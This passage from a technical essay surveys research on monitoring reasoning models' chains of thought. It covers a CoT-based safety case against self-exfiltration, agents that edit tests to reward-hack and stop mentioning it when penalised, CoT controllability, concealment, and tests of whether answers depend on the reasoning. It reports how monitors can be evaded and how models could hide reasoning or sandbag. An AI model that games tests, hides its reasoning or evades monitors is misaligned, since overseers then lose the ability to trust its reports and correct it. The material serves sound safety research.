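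The aggregate figures don't measure how often Astra bypasses a CoT it writes. Measuring that would require editing the CoT and checking whether the answer changes. No-CoT tests can help overseers decide where to look for bypassing. It is unlikely on problems that a model almost never solves without a CoT, but on problems the model nearly always solves without one, an overseer should not assume that the CoT matters.

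### A safety case that needs a weak model

Some arguments for safety don't need the step from "can" to "does". In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasons and evidence for thinking that its AI system will probably not cause a catastrophe. Schulz proposes one with two parts:

1. The model lacks dangerous capabilities when it operates without its CoT.
2. A monitor can detect any dangerous capability that the CoT makes possible.

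A model might try to copy itself out of its developer's servers. If it can't plan and carry out the escape without writing down intermediate steps, the monitor can stop it when those steps appear. Pachocki similarly describes the benefit of CoT monitoring as being able to monitor the increase in capability that comes from reasoning. Anything the model can do without reasoning isn't part of that increase.

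Schulz's argument is attractive because it doesn't require the CoT to be a faithful account of the model's thinking. The model can write irrelevant passages, or justify a harmless answer after the fact, as long as it can't do the dangerous reasoning outside the CoT. The first part of the argument therefore needs evidence that the model *can't* do the tasks that matter without its CoT, and evidence that it usually relies on the CoT isn't enough.

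Schulz judged in October 2025 that building a bioweapon or escaping from a server was probably impossible "in a single forward pass". Astra's horizon makes the first part of that judgment harder to defend, and a 50% horizon understates the problem, because a developer worried about catastrophe would want the chance of success to be far below one half. With the curve from the table (*b* = 1), Sol's horizon of 3.6 minutes implies a 1% chance of success on tasks that take a person about 6 hours, and Astra's horizon of 30.9 minutes implies the same chance on tasks that take about 51 hours. If the curve falls more steeply (*b* = 2), those times are about 36 minutes and 5 hours. Under either curve, Astra would sometimes succeed without a CoT at many tasks that Sol would almost always have failed.

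These figures apply to dangerous tasks only if those tasks resemble competition problems, which is a large assumption. An escape might depend more on information about the particular servers than on difficult reasoning, and then a horizon in mathematics would be a poor guide. Schulz recommends the more direct approach of running the usual tests for dangerous capabilities with the CoT disabled.

Such tests can overstate or understate what a model can do without a readable CoT. Schulz uses "overshooting" for overstatement that occurs when the tester fails to block reasoning completely, for example because the model works through the problem in its reply to the user. Undershooting means failing to bring out the model's full no-CoT capability, which may happen if the tester provides no filler tokens or the model performs badly on purpose. Undershooting is the more dangerous error for this safety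 case because it makes the model look weaker than it is.

An agent with its CoT turned off can still run a command, read the result and choose another command, hundreds of times in a row. Each pass can use the text of earlier commands and results, so the agent isn't limited to what it can work out in one pass. Forbidding tool use would make a test of the agent's abilities without CoT cleaner but less relevant to deployment. A better test would remove only the reasoning and leave the agent its tools, and the developer would then need a monitor that can interpret the agent's actions. AISI was unable to complete its agentic tests of Astra's monitorability, so its figures don't show what an agent can do without CoT.

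The second part of the case has some support. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade monitors, the company found no sign that the model could hide reasoning that a task required. But the CoT that a task requires need not be incriminating. A model could use its CoT to work out a train timetable for a plan that it never mentions. In Bürger and colleagues' diagnosis experiment, a fact influenced necessary reasoning but almost never appeared in it. A monitor therefore has to recognise the dangerous part of the reasoning as well as read the text.

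Schulz writes that if a model can cause a catastrophe without monitorable reasoning, that route needs a separate safety case that does not rely on CoT monitoring. As models become able to do more without a CoT, the overall case for safety depends more on these other arguments, even if every CoT the models write remains readable.

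## How training changes what the reasoning text contains

Training can make a CoT less useful to an overseer even if the model's abilities stay the same. In a VAE, the KL term penalizes any information in the latent variable. Developers have put several other pressures on reasoning models' CoTs, often by accident, and some of them hardly resemble the KL term.

### Penalising what the CoT says

A developer whose monitor catches cheating in CoTs might try to train the cheating away by lowering the reward whenever the monitor flags a CoT. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) was the first paper to show experimentally how this can go wrong.

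While training a leading model, OpenAI first used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to monitor it for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The leading model had found two ways to pass coding tests without doing the work. GPT-4o caught 60% of these hacks when it saw only the model's actions, and 95% when it also read the model's chain of thought (CoT).

Baker and colleagues then trained a less advanced agent to repair code that failed its tests. They told it not to edit the tests but did not prevent it from doing so. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the agent cheated increasingly often and wrote openly about it in its CoT. Halfway through training, a monitor that read only the CoT caught almost every case.

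A second agent earned the reward only if it passed the tests without setting off the monitor. It cheated less than the first agent and produced more genuine solutions. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of the cheating. In a typical case, the agent discussed possible fixes and files to check in its CoT, then rewrote a test to make it pass.

To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest attempt passes 40% of the time. Cheating passes every time if the agent writes a plan for it in the CoT, and 70% of the time otherwise. The monitor catches 95% of the written plans. Without the penalty, cheating with a written plan earns the most. With the penalty, it earns an average of 0.05, while cheating without a written plan earns 0.7 and honesty earns 0.4, so training favours cheating without a written plan. If that kind of cheating worked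 only 20% of the time, training would favour honesty. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the hacks they studied were simple and that complex ones may be hard to carry out without explicit reasoning. That protection weakens as models become able to do more without a CoT.

Baker and colleagues compared the penalty with leaving the first agent's training unchanged and discarding any solution that the monitor flagged, for up to 32 attempts per task. Early in training, the penalised agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated no more often. But about a quarter of the way through training, its rate of undetected cheating began to rise quickly. A developer with a reliable measure of cheating could stop training before then, but would have little need for a CoT monitor if that measure covered every task.

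*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

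If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, then every 1,000 hacks at the start became 1,260 by the end. The number the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth, from 888 to about 800, while the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 460. This estimate is rough because it combines two measures, but it suggests that the penalty changed the model's vocabulary much more than its behaviour.

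Unlike the KL term, the penalty in these two cases applies only to one kind of content. A model can leave that content out and keep using the CoT for everything else. The CoT then becomes less informative about cheating, but the answer may rely on the CoT as much as before.

Rewards that depend on the CoT's content don't always do this. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* (2026) argues that the effect depends on how the reward for the CoT interacts with the reward for the output. If producing a high-scoring CoT also helps the model reach the right output, training reinforces transparent and useful reasoning. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the monitor penalised the easiest way to pass the tests. The paper's framework correctly predicted changes in monitorability on two tasks, inserting hidden flaws in code and keeping track of coin flips.

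### Small amounts of accidental pressure

Large developers now try to keep CoTs away from the systems that assign rewards, but they have made mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, some of the language models that graded OpenAI's models during training had access to the CoTs. This affected 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of the CoTs to the reward function during the training of three models.

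Redwood Research, a safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of its added concern. It is still concerned that a model could learn to stop writing about a rare topic without any change in its average monitorability score. Suppose a model mentions power-seeking aims in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be about 15 attempts per million.

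Redwood suggests that even this tiny fraction of attempts could be more training than most experiments on the subject have used, because a leading model's training is enormous. It tentatively puts the chance that the accident suppressed this kind of admission at 3%. If it did, the CoT would probably still reveal a harmful action that the model was planning, but overseers would have lost an early warning about its aims.

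Using a monitor to improve the training environment could also put weak pressure on the CoT. When OpenAI's monitor flagged a hack, the researchers often fixed the flaw that allowed it. Hacks that left no sign in the CoT survived, and later training could reinforce them. Baker and colleagues found no evidence of this effect but thought it deserved further study.

### Penalising length

Of these pressures, a length penalty is the most similar to the KL term, because it penalises use of the channel whatever the text says, including sentences that would be useful to a monitor but don't help with the task. Suppose a coding agent writes 30 tokens noting that the user forbade changes to the tests, and then changes them anyway. At the earlier rate of 0.0001 per token, the note lowers the reward by 0.003 without helping the agent pass, so the penalty favours leaving it out. A length penalty should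 therefore remove what a model writes out of habit before it removes the steps the model needs. In the terms of Korbak and colleagues, it weakens propensity first, and necessity only as the model learns to do the steps internally.

The two penalties also measure different things. The KL term is at least as large as the information in the latent variable, so an encoder can't lower its penalty by packing the same information into a shorter code. A reasoning model can lower its penalty by switching to a dense shorthand. Its answer might then rely on the CoT as much as before, but a human reader would understand less of the CoT.

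The evidence on CoT length is less direct than the evidence on penalising content. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer CoTs are typically more monitorable, but this correlation doesn't show what a model loses when training shortens its CoTs. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) provides more direct evidence, since one of the models it studied had become less monitorable through CoT compression. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that a length penalty could push reasoning into a model's activations, although they had not yet seen shorter CoTs cause a problem. OpenAI has since linked Astra's decline in monitorability to shorter CoTs, though not to direct training pressure.

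### Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning

Many organisations adapt an existing reasoning model to their own field by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on example questions and answers. The examples usually contain no CoTs. If *x* is the question, *e* an empty CoT and *a* the example answer, the loss is

−log *p*(*e*|*x*) − log *p*(*a*|*x*, *e*)

The first term is lowest when the model always leaves its CoT empty. If the model initially leaves it empty one time in a hundred, this term is 6.6 bits, and it falls to zero as the model learns to stop writing out its reasoning.

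In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) measured how quickly this happens. They call a CoT valid if it is complete, non-empty, and clearly separate from the answer. An invalid CoT may be missing, empty, or truncated (started but never properly finished). They also report accuracy on only the answers with a valid CoT. If the share of valid CoTs falls while this accuracy stays high, the model can still reason well in writing but does so less often.

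Twist and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on chemistry questions and tested them on chemistry, school mathematics and programming. When a response contains no reasoning, some models' standard format includes an empty reasoning block, while other models' format omits the block. They tried both formats on each model. The table gives the share of valid CoTs at the end of training.

| Model | Chemistry, standard format | Chemistry, other format | School mathematics, standard format |
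|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Nemotron-7B | 0% | 0% | about 100% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 0% | 71% | 58% |
| Olmo-3-7B | about 60% | about 60% | 45% |

Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B kept improving at chemistry, reaching 50–57% accuracy, even as their valid chains of thought disappeared. A developer tracking only accuracy would have thought the fine-tuning was going well.

On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy fell to 80%, but it was still 98% when the CoT was valid, which implies about 53% on answers without a valid CoT. Some of that gap may arise because the model skipped its CoT on harder questions, but the CoTs probably still helped. The KL term leads a VAE to stop using its latent variable when the benefit is smaller than the penalty, whereas this loss never measures the benefit of a CoT, because it trains the answer only after an empty one.

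Loss masking removes the first term from the loss, so training no longer rewards the model for writing nothing. For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, this preserved much more valid reasoning on chemistry and kept the share of valid CoTs high on the other tests. But it also lowered Qwen3-8B's chemistry accuracy, which peaked at 44–47%.

The benefit is less clear for the other two models. With masking, Llama-R1-8B ended with 54% or 62% valid CoTs on chemistry, depending on which tokens the loss excluded, compared with 0% in its standard format and 71% with an unmasked empty block. Similarly, Olmo-3-7B kept 80% valid CoTs on school mathematics with an unmasked empty block, and 53% or 69% with masking. Each figure comes from two training runs and 256 test questions, so differences of about ten points are only suggestive. But for these two models, the format may have mattered more than the masking.

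Twist and colleagues also added CoTs written by GPT-5-mini to the training data. Llama-R1-8B then produced valid CoTs nearly all the time, but Olmo-3-7B did so for only 22% of the school mathematics questions, mainly because it left many CoTs unfinished.

Masking also keeps the second term, which trains the model to answer directly from the question. Masking could therefore preserve the CoT while strengthening the direct path from question to answer. The study can't show whether this happened, because it measured only whether a valid CoT was present. Twist and colleagues say they have not established that the surviving CoTs contributed to the answers.

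### Rewarding only the outcome

Reinforcement learning on outcomes does not penalize the CoT unless the developer adds a penalty. It might even make CoTs easier to monitor. Baker and colleagues argue that, because models learn from human text, the CoTs most useful for reaching a correct answer are likely to be relevant and in ordinary language. Training on outcomes would reinforce these CoTs. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that monitorability can rise as a by-product of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers.

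Other results are less encouraging, but they concern CoT controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about the form or content of its own CoT. This is different from monitorability, and a model could be high in both if it wrote its reasoning plainly by default and was also good at changing how it writes when asked.

OpenAI introduced a benchmark called CoT-Control in March 2026. It has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing test with an instruction about the CoT, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain keywords, or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of CoTs that comply. OpenAI tested 13 models, and the leading ones scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models often wrote in the CoT that they were breaking the instruction, and then continued to break it.

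OpenAI found the low controllability scores reassuring. The trend during training also looked good, with one small Olmo model's score falling more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Larger models scored somewhat higher than smaller ones, but models that reasoned for longer scored lower. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but admitted it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

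Compliance rates later rose. When OpenAI compared three of its models on CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Limiting the comparison to one range of lengths matters because Astra tends to write shorter CoTs, which are easier to control.

The rise may look more sudden than the underlying change. Suppose a CoT has 40 sentences and the model has to follow the instruction in every one. If it succeeds in each sentence 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 1.5% of its CoTs will comply. At 95% per sentence, 13% will comply, and at 99%, 67% will. A fairly steady improvement in following instructions could therefore produce a jump like the one from GPT-5.5 Thinking to Astra. But hiding a plan also requires keeping it out of the whole text, so the score for the whole CoT is more relevant to an overseer.

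Pachocki and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning, like model-generated data, can increase controllability, contrary to the trend in the small Olmo model. A speculative explanation that fits both findings is that the effect depends on what the training rewards. Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers may do little to reward following instructions about style. Training on a wide range of tasks with detailed instructions might improve that skill, and the improvement could carry over to the CoT.

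Redwood Research points out that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones. If an earlier model had learned to leave something out of its CoTs, its successor could inherit the omission even if nobody graded the successor's CoTs. Redwood thinks that this inheritance, or the effect of training on final outputs, could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental CoT grading.

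According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its CoT better than any model available in October 2026, but nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Controllability therefore doesn't always rise with each new generation of models, and developers may have relied on CoT monitoring for models that could control their CoTs quite well.

### Bypass and concealment

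A model can bypass a CoT it no longer needs without intending to, just as posterior collapse can occur without intent. To conceal something, however, a model must intend to keep it from its overseer and write its CoT accordingly. This would require controllability, the ability to control what its CoT contains, which has no counterpart in a VAE.

Baker and colleagues describe the agent in their experiment as hiding its intent when it hacks silently, but it might have learned only a habit of not writing about hacks. Training on the monitor's verdicts makes unflagged CoTs more probable whether or not the model has any notion of a monitor. Varying whether the model believes that someone is reading would be one way to tell habit from concealment. A habit should persist either way, while concealment should be more common when the model expects a reader. In March, OpenAI found that telling models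 about monitoring raised their controllability scores slightly. That shows some sensitivity to being watched, but the models were following instructions about style and had nothing to hide.

*Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's monitorability fell in its standard evaluations. These include conditions in which OpenAI does nothing to change the signals that the model gives to monitors. Shorter CoTs could explain a decline under those conditions, without any concealment. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors in separate tests, the model sometimes succeeded, probably mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. These results suggest that Astra is better able to conceal its reasoning but not more inclined to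 misbehave.

A model's intentions are hard to judge, however, because much of the evidence about them comes from its chain of thought. Redwood Research warns that if training has made the chain of thought misleading, investigators may see a model behave badly and wrongly conclude that it didn't mean to.

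## Testing whether the output depends on the channel

A no-CoT test shows what a model can do without the channel. To measure how much the output depends on the channel when it is present, a tester has to intervene. The tester holds the input *x* fixed, replaces the channel's content *c* with different content *c*′, and measures the change in the output *y*:

reliance = D(*p*(*y*|*x*, *c*), *p*(*y*|*x*, *c*′))

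Here D is any measure of the difference between two distributions. The simplest choice is the drop in the probability of the original answer.

The tester has to edit the CoT because observation can't show that the answer depends on it. CoTs that contain the number 408 usually precede the answer 408, but the question could cause both. If the tester changes only the CoT and the answer changes, the CoT must have caused the change. The result depends on the choice of *c*′, since a model's answer may change when a digit in the CoT is changed but not when an adjective is.

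### Swapping the latent variable

*What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) applies this test to a text VAE. The decoder receives the true preceding words as usual, but its latent value *z* comes from encoding a different sentence. Under a strong KL penalty, this swap barely changed the predicted word probabilities. The free bits method lets each latent dimension reach some KL divergence before the penalty increases. With this method, *z* kept more information about the encoded sentence, and the swap had a larger effect.

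A replacement taken from another sentence avoids a problem that can arise with one drawn from the prior. The encoder's average output can be far from the prior, as in Hoffman and Johnson's larger VAE, so a draw from the prior might be a value that the decoder rarely received in training.

The two-bit example shows why it matters where the tester measures the effect. The sequential decoder sets the first bit equal to *z* three times out of four and then copies it to the second. For the data 00, the reconstruction loss is 0.4 bits when *z* is 0 and 2 bits when *z* is 1. The whole difference comes from the first bit, because the decoder predicts the second bit from the true first bit. A tester who looked only at the second bit would conclude that the decoder ignores *z*. If the decoder had to generate both bits itself, swapping *z* from 0 to 1 would raise the probability of 11 from one quarter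 to three quarters.

A positive KL term doesn't prove that the decoder uses *z*, because the encoder may put information in *z* that the decoder ignores. If that happened in the two-bit example, the KL term and the mutual information would both be 1 bit, but swapping *z* wouldn't change the reconstruction loss. The three figures that He and colleagues report for each model (KL term, mutual information and number of active dimensions) describe only the encoder's output, so they can mislead partway through training, before the encoder has dropped the unused information.

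### Five edits to a chain of thought

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard edits for CoTs. On a few multiple-choice datasets, changing the CoT sometimes, but not always, changed the answer.

The tester can cut the CoT short and make the model answer at once. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn this into a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). If *p*ₖ is the probability of the original answer after the first *k* of *T* tokens, then

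CIR = (1/*T*) Σₖ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T), for *k* from 1 to *T*

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that is 0 when the probabilities are equal and at most 1 bit. If the answer's probability is 0.1 for the first nine tenths of the CoT and then jumps to 0.9, the score is about 0.48. If the jump comes after the first tenth, the score is 0.05.

Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 reasoning tasks with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The score fell on 19 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They conclude that where the score ended near zero, the model had effectively chosen its answer before it started writing. The score alone can't establish this, because the sum leaves out the case of no CoT. The model that scores 0.05 in the example may have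 badly needed the first tenth of its CoT. But Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer directly, and on the tasks where its reasoning scored lowest, direct answering did as well or better. That is good evidence that the model could do without the CoT on those tasks, and that reliance on the CoT can decline when the reward depends only on the final answer.

The tester can also insert an error into the CoT instead of cutting it. Lanham and colleagues had a separate pretrained model write the errors. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one intermediate step, deleted everything after it and had the tested model continue. It reported that the CoT's influence on the answer depends on how hard the task is. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that most of this influence comes from the early and middle steps. On school mathematics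 problems with six-step CoTs, the sixth step had a negligible or even negative effect.

Paraphrasing a model's CoT can test whether the wording encodes hidden reasoning. Lanham and colleagues reworded a growing share of each CoT, starting from the beginning, and let the model write the rest. If the wording had carried a hidden code, a paraphrase that stopped midway would have destroyed the work done so far, and agreement with the original answer should have stayed flat or fallen as the reworded part grew. For most tasks, agreement rose smoothly. This is evidence against an important hidden code, but the model dates from 2023, before developers trained models so heavily to reason.

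The tester can also replace the CoT with filler. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a single "...", on the grounds that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements, and counts a CoT as faithful if the answer changes. But this replacement removes the model's extra computation as well as the CoT's content. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Changing a relevant step should change the answer systematically, and an equal amount of computation without that content should not restore the benefit.

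Finally, the tester can remove the CoT altogether, as in a no-CoT test.

### Telling three failures apart

Liu and colleagues combined removal, paraphrase and filler to distinguish the three failures they call pathologies: post-hoc, encoded and internalised reasoning. Let *a* be −log *p*(answer) after the model's own CoT, and *b* the same quantity after an edit. Their metrics are

Necessity = (*b* − *a*) / (*b* + *a*), after removing the CoT

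Paraphrasability = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*), after rewording it

Substantivity = (*b* − *a*) / (*b* + *a*), after replacing it with an equally long CoT about an unrelated task

Each lies between −1 and 1. The table gives the pattern they expected for each kind of reasoning.

| Reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | positive | near 0 | positive |
| Encoded | positive | negative | positive |
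| Internalised | positive | near 0 | near 0 |
| Post-hoc | near 0 | no prediction | no prediction |

They checked this on the small models they had trained to show each failure. The three tasks were counting the swaps that make a binary string alternate, calendar arithmetic, and finding the largest connected region in a grid. A similar small model solved 15–18% of these problems without a CoT and more than 90% with one.

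As training went on, the Necessity metric identified the post-hoc model, Paraphrasability identified the encoded model, and Substantivity identified the internalised model on all three tasks. The separation was imperfect. On the grid task, the sign of encoded reasoning was clearest early in training and then faded.

The metrics are better at comparing models than at judging a single CoT. Depending on the paraphraser, the encoded model's Paraphrasability averaged between −0.02 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.06. If the scores follow a bell curve, between a fifth and a third of the encoded CoTs would score above zero. Liu and colleagues suggest running the metrics on deployed models, which would require averaging the scores over many CoTs.

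The formulas also behave oddly when a model is nearly certain. These probabilities are invented.

| Probability without CoT | Probability with CoT | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.82 |

In the last row, the model hardly needs its CoT, but the CoT scores as more necessary than in the row above. This happens because the metric compares the sizes of two surprisals, and 0.99 is ten times as far from certainty as 0.999. A capable model could therefore get a good score on questions it almost always answers correctly without reasoning, so it helps to check the raw probabilities too.

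The post-hoc model was an easy case, because its prompt still contained the answer after Liu and colleagues removed the CoT. The experiment shows only that Necessity detects an open side path.

### Reasoning written from a known answer

Developers sometimes create training data by giving a model a question with its answer and asking for the reasoning in between. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the known answer shapes such text. Their tests run in the opposite direction from the others, since they ask how the answer affects the reasoning. They use three measures:

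- Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the CoT, leaving out words already in the question and giving rarer words more weight.
- Trajectory anchoring is the average drop in the model's uncertainty about the next token when it can see the answer.
- Probabilistic anchoring is the fraction of the answer's surprisal that the CoT removes.

As a remedy, Peng and colleagues told a small Qwen model not to reveal the answer until the end. Fewer of the answer's words then appeared in the reasoning, but trajectory anchoring increased. They attribute this to the model having to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it. An overseer who looked for rationalisation by checking whether the answer appeared too early would have been reassured, even though the answer's influence had grown.

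Trajectory anchoring can miss some of the answer's influence because it compares only how uncertain the model is with and without the answer. Suppose the next word is "even" with probability 0.9 and "odd" with probability 0.1, and seeing the answer reverses these. This token adds nothing to the score because the uncertainty is unchanged, even though the KL divergence between the two distributions is 2.5 bits. Probabilistic anchoring can also give sound reasoning a high score, since a sound derivation makes its answer easier to predict, so only an unusually high score is suspicious.

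### Errors that the model repairs

Inserting an error works as a test only if the model carries the error forward. In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, to add pairs of three-digit numbers. They changed a digit in one step of the CoT, let the model continue, and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand.

| What the model did next | Share |
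|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Gave the right answer without acknowledging the error | 13.3% |
| Added a step that made the error harmless | 10.0% |
| Carried the error through to the answer | 3.3% |

A tester who compared only the final answers would find reliance in 3.3% of cases and apparent bypass in the rest. But in most of the apparent bypass cases, the model had processed the faulty step and corrected it. Kang and colleagues criticise Lanham and colleagues' measure for this reason. An automated judge that labelled all 3,072 continuations found somewhat fewer corrections (66.6%) and more errors carried through (11.7%), but these differences don't change the conclusion much.

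The corrections are hard to interpret. The model may have been following the CoT and noticed an error, or it may have already known the total and noticed that the CoT was heading toward a different one. The cases in the second row are clearer, because the written reasoning supports one number and the answer gives another. *RFEVAL* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tests for this mismatch separately. It counts reasoning as faithful only if the stance stays consistent through to the answer and intervening on the reasoning changes the answer.

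A model can also repair an error without visibly correcting it. When Kang and colleagues changed a digit in one step, the model's next result followed the change only 21.1% of the time. A transformer draws on earlier positions in the text through a mechanism called attention. When they forced the model to use attention patterns recorded from other problems without errors, the result followed the change 73.3% of the time. With patterns recorded from problems that contained an inserted error, the rate was 14.7%, so forcing alone did not cause the increase.

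The model apparently uses this step when it looks right and turns to other sources when it looks wrong. If so, the ordinary test greatly understated how much the model relies on the step in normal use. The evidence comes from simple addition and from the step Kang and colleagues studied most closely; most other steps showed the pattern less strongly. Even so, it means that we can't conclude that a model doesn't use its CoT just because its answer survived an inserted error. The frozen-attention test requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

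### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose a model can produce the answer to 17 × 24 without its CoT, but also derives it there. If a tester deletes the CoT, the answer stays 408 because the model can still produce it directly. The answer would also stay the same if the tester could block this direct route, since the model could use the CoT instead. Taken at face value, the two results would imply that the answer depends on neither route.

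The same is true of the coding agent from the beginning. It made the same edit without its three paragraphs of reasoning, but it may still have followed them when they were there. Deleting them is therefore almost no use for estimating how often the agent bypasses its CoT.

A tester can make the two routes lead to different answers by changing the CoT so that it leads to 418. If the model answers 418, the CoT determined the answer. If it answers 408, the direct route may have determined the answer, or the model may have repaired the error in the CoT. Either way, the test shows what the model does when the routes conflict, and the model may rely on each route to a different degree when both lead to the same answer.

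Redundancy inside the CoT causes a similar problem. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) remove one sentence at a time and check whether the answer changes. If a model derives 408 in its CoT, checks it by another method and then repeats it, deleting any one of those sentences won't change the answer, even if deleting all three would. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that removing half of a model's reasoning barely reduces its performance. That could mean that the model doesn't use its reasoning, or only that the reasoning is repetitive.

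One of Kang and colleagues' own results is open to this second reading. They changed the total at the end of the derivation, and half the time the model still gave the original total. They infer that in those cases it had determined the answer independently of the CoT. But the two numbers that add up to the original total were still in the text, so the model could have added them again.

Deleting sentences in groups would expose this kind of redundancy, but a CoT of 20 sentences has about a million possible groups. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a causal model to the parts of a single CoT and estimates each part's effect on the probability of what follows. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of parts. On five datasets, these estimates predicted the effects of edits better than other methods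 did, though the method uses too few runs to check every combination in which one sentence might back up another.

### Text the model would not have written

Unnatural edits can make reliance look too high, whereas repair and redundancy make it look too low. A model that has always answered after a long CoT may do badly after an empty one just because the situation is unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues warn that this could inflate their scores for models trained heavily on one CoT format. Two of their edits also change the prompt, by telling the model not to reason or to reason about something else, so the input isn't strictly fixed.

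Tests that insert text into a model's reasoning raise a related doubt. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes placing hints in the reasoning of three open models, with 100 samples per question, to see whether the answers shifted. A shift proves that text in that position can change the answer, but not that the model's own text normally does, since a forceful hint may have an effect that ordinary reasoning lacks. Kang and colleagues cite a similar problem inside networks, where changing a representation that usually plays no part can activate a dormant pathway.

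Smaller edits reduce the risk. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) studied a model that reasons about a visual scene and then chooses where to move. The model wrote its own CoT, and then only the direction words were changed, for example from "turn left" to "turn right". The quality of its decisions collapsed about as badly as it did after a much larger change to the CoT. This result counts against bypass, because even copying direction words from the CoT is a form of reliance on it. It doesn't prove the paper's claim that the model follows the reasoning rather than merely copying those words, since a model that copied them would have failed in the same way.

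The closest equivalent to the VAE swap would be to replace a model's CoT with another that the same model wrote for the same question but that led to a different answer. The replacement would be natural text, and any mistakes in it would be the model's own. But this test is impossible when every CoT the model writes for a question leads to the same answer. This will often happen on questions that are easy for the model, which it is also most likely to be able to answer without its CoT.

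## Testing whether the channel tells a monitor enough

To test whether the channel is informative, rather than whether the model relies on it, a tester gives the unaltered channel to a reader. A channel can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a coding agent writes "I'll hard-code the values the tests expect" and then does so. If it makes the same edit after a tester deletes that sentence, the edit didn't rely on the sentence, but the sentence still gave the monitor all the information it needed. The diagnosis experiment by Bürger and colleagues shows the opposite case. The model needed its CoT to reach the right diagnosis, and a note querying whether the patient took thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24% of the correct answers, but the reasoning almost never gave that note any weight.

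### Measuring what a latent variable carries

The simplest measure for a VAE is the average KL divergence of each latent dimension from the prior. If the encoder returns a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the divergence in nats is

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

An average near zero proves that the dimension carries almost nothing, but a large one may be mostly mismatch with the prior.

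Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, instead counted active units, which are dimensions where the variance of the encoder's mean is above 0.01. This rule ignores σ, so it can also give wrong results. The table shows four invented dimensions. The mean follows a bell curve in the dimensions where it varies.

| What the encoder returns | Average KL | Active? | Information carried |
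|---|---|---|---|
| Mean always 0, σ always 0.5 | 0.46 bits | no | none |
| Mean with variance 0.02, σ always 1 | 0.01 bits | yes | 0.01 bits |
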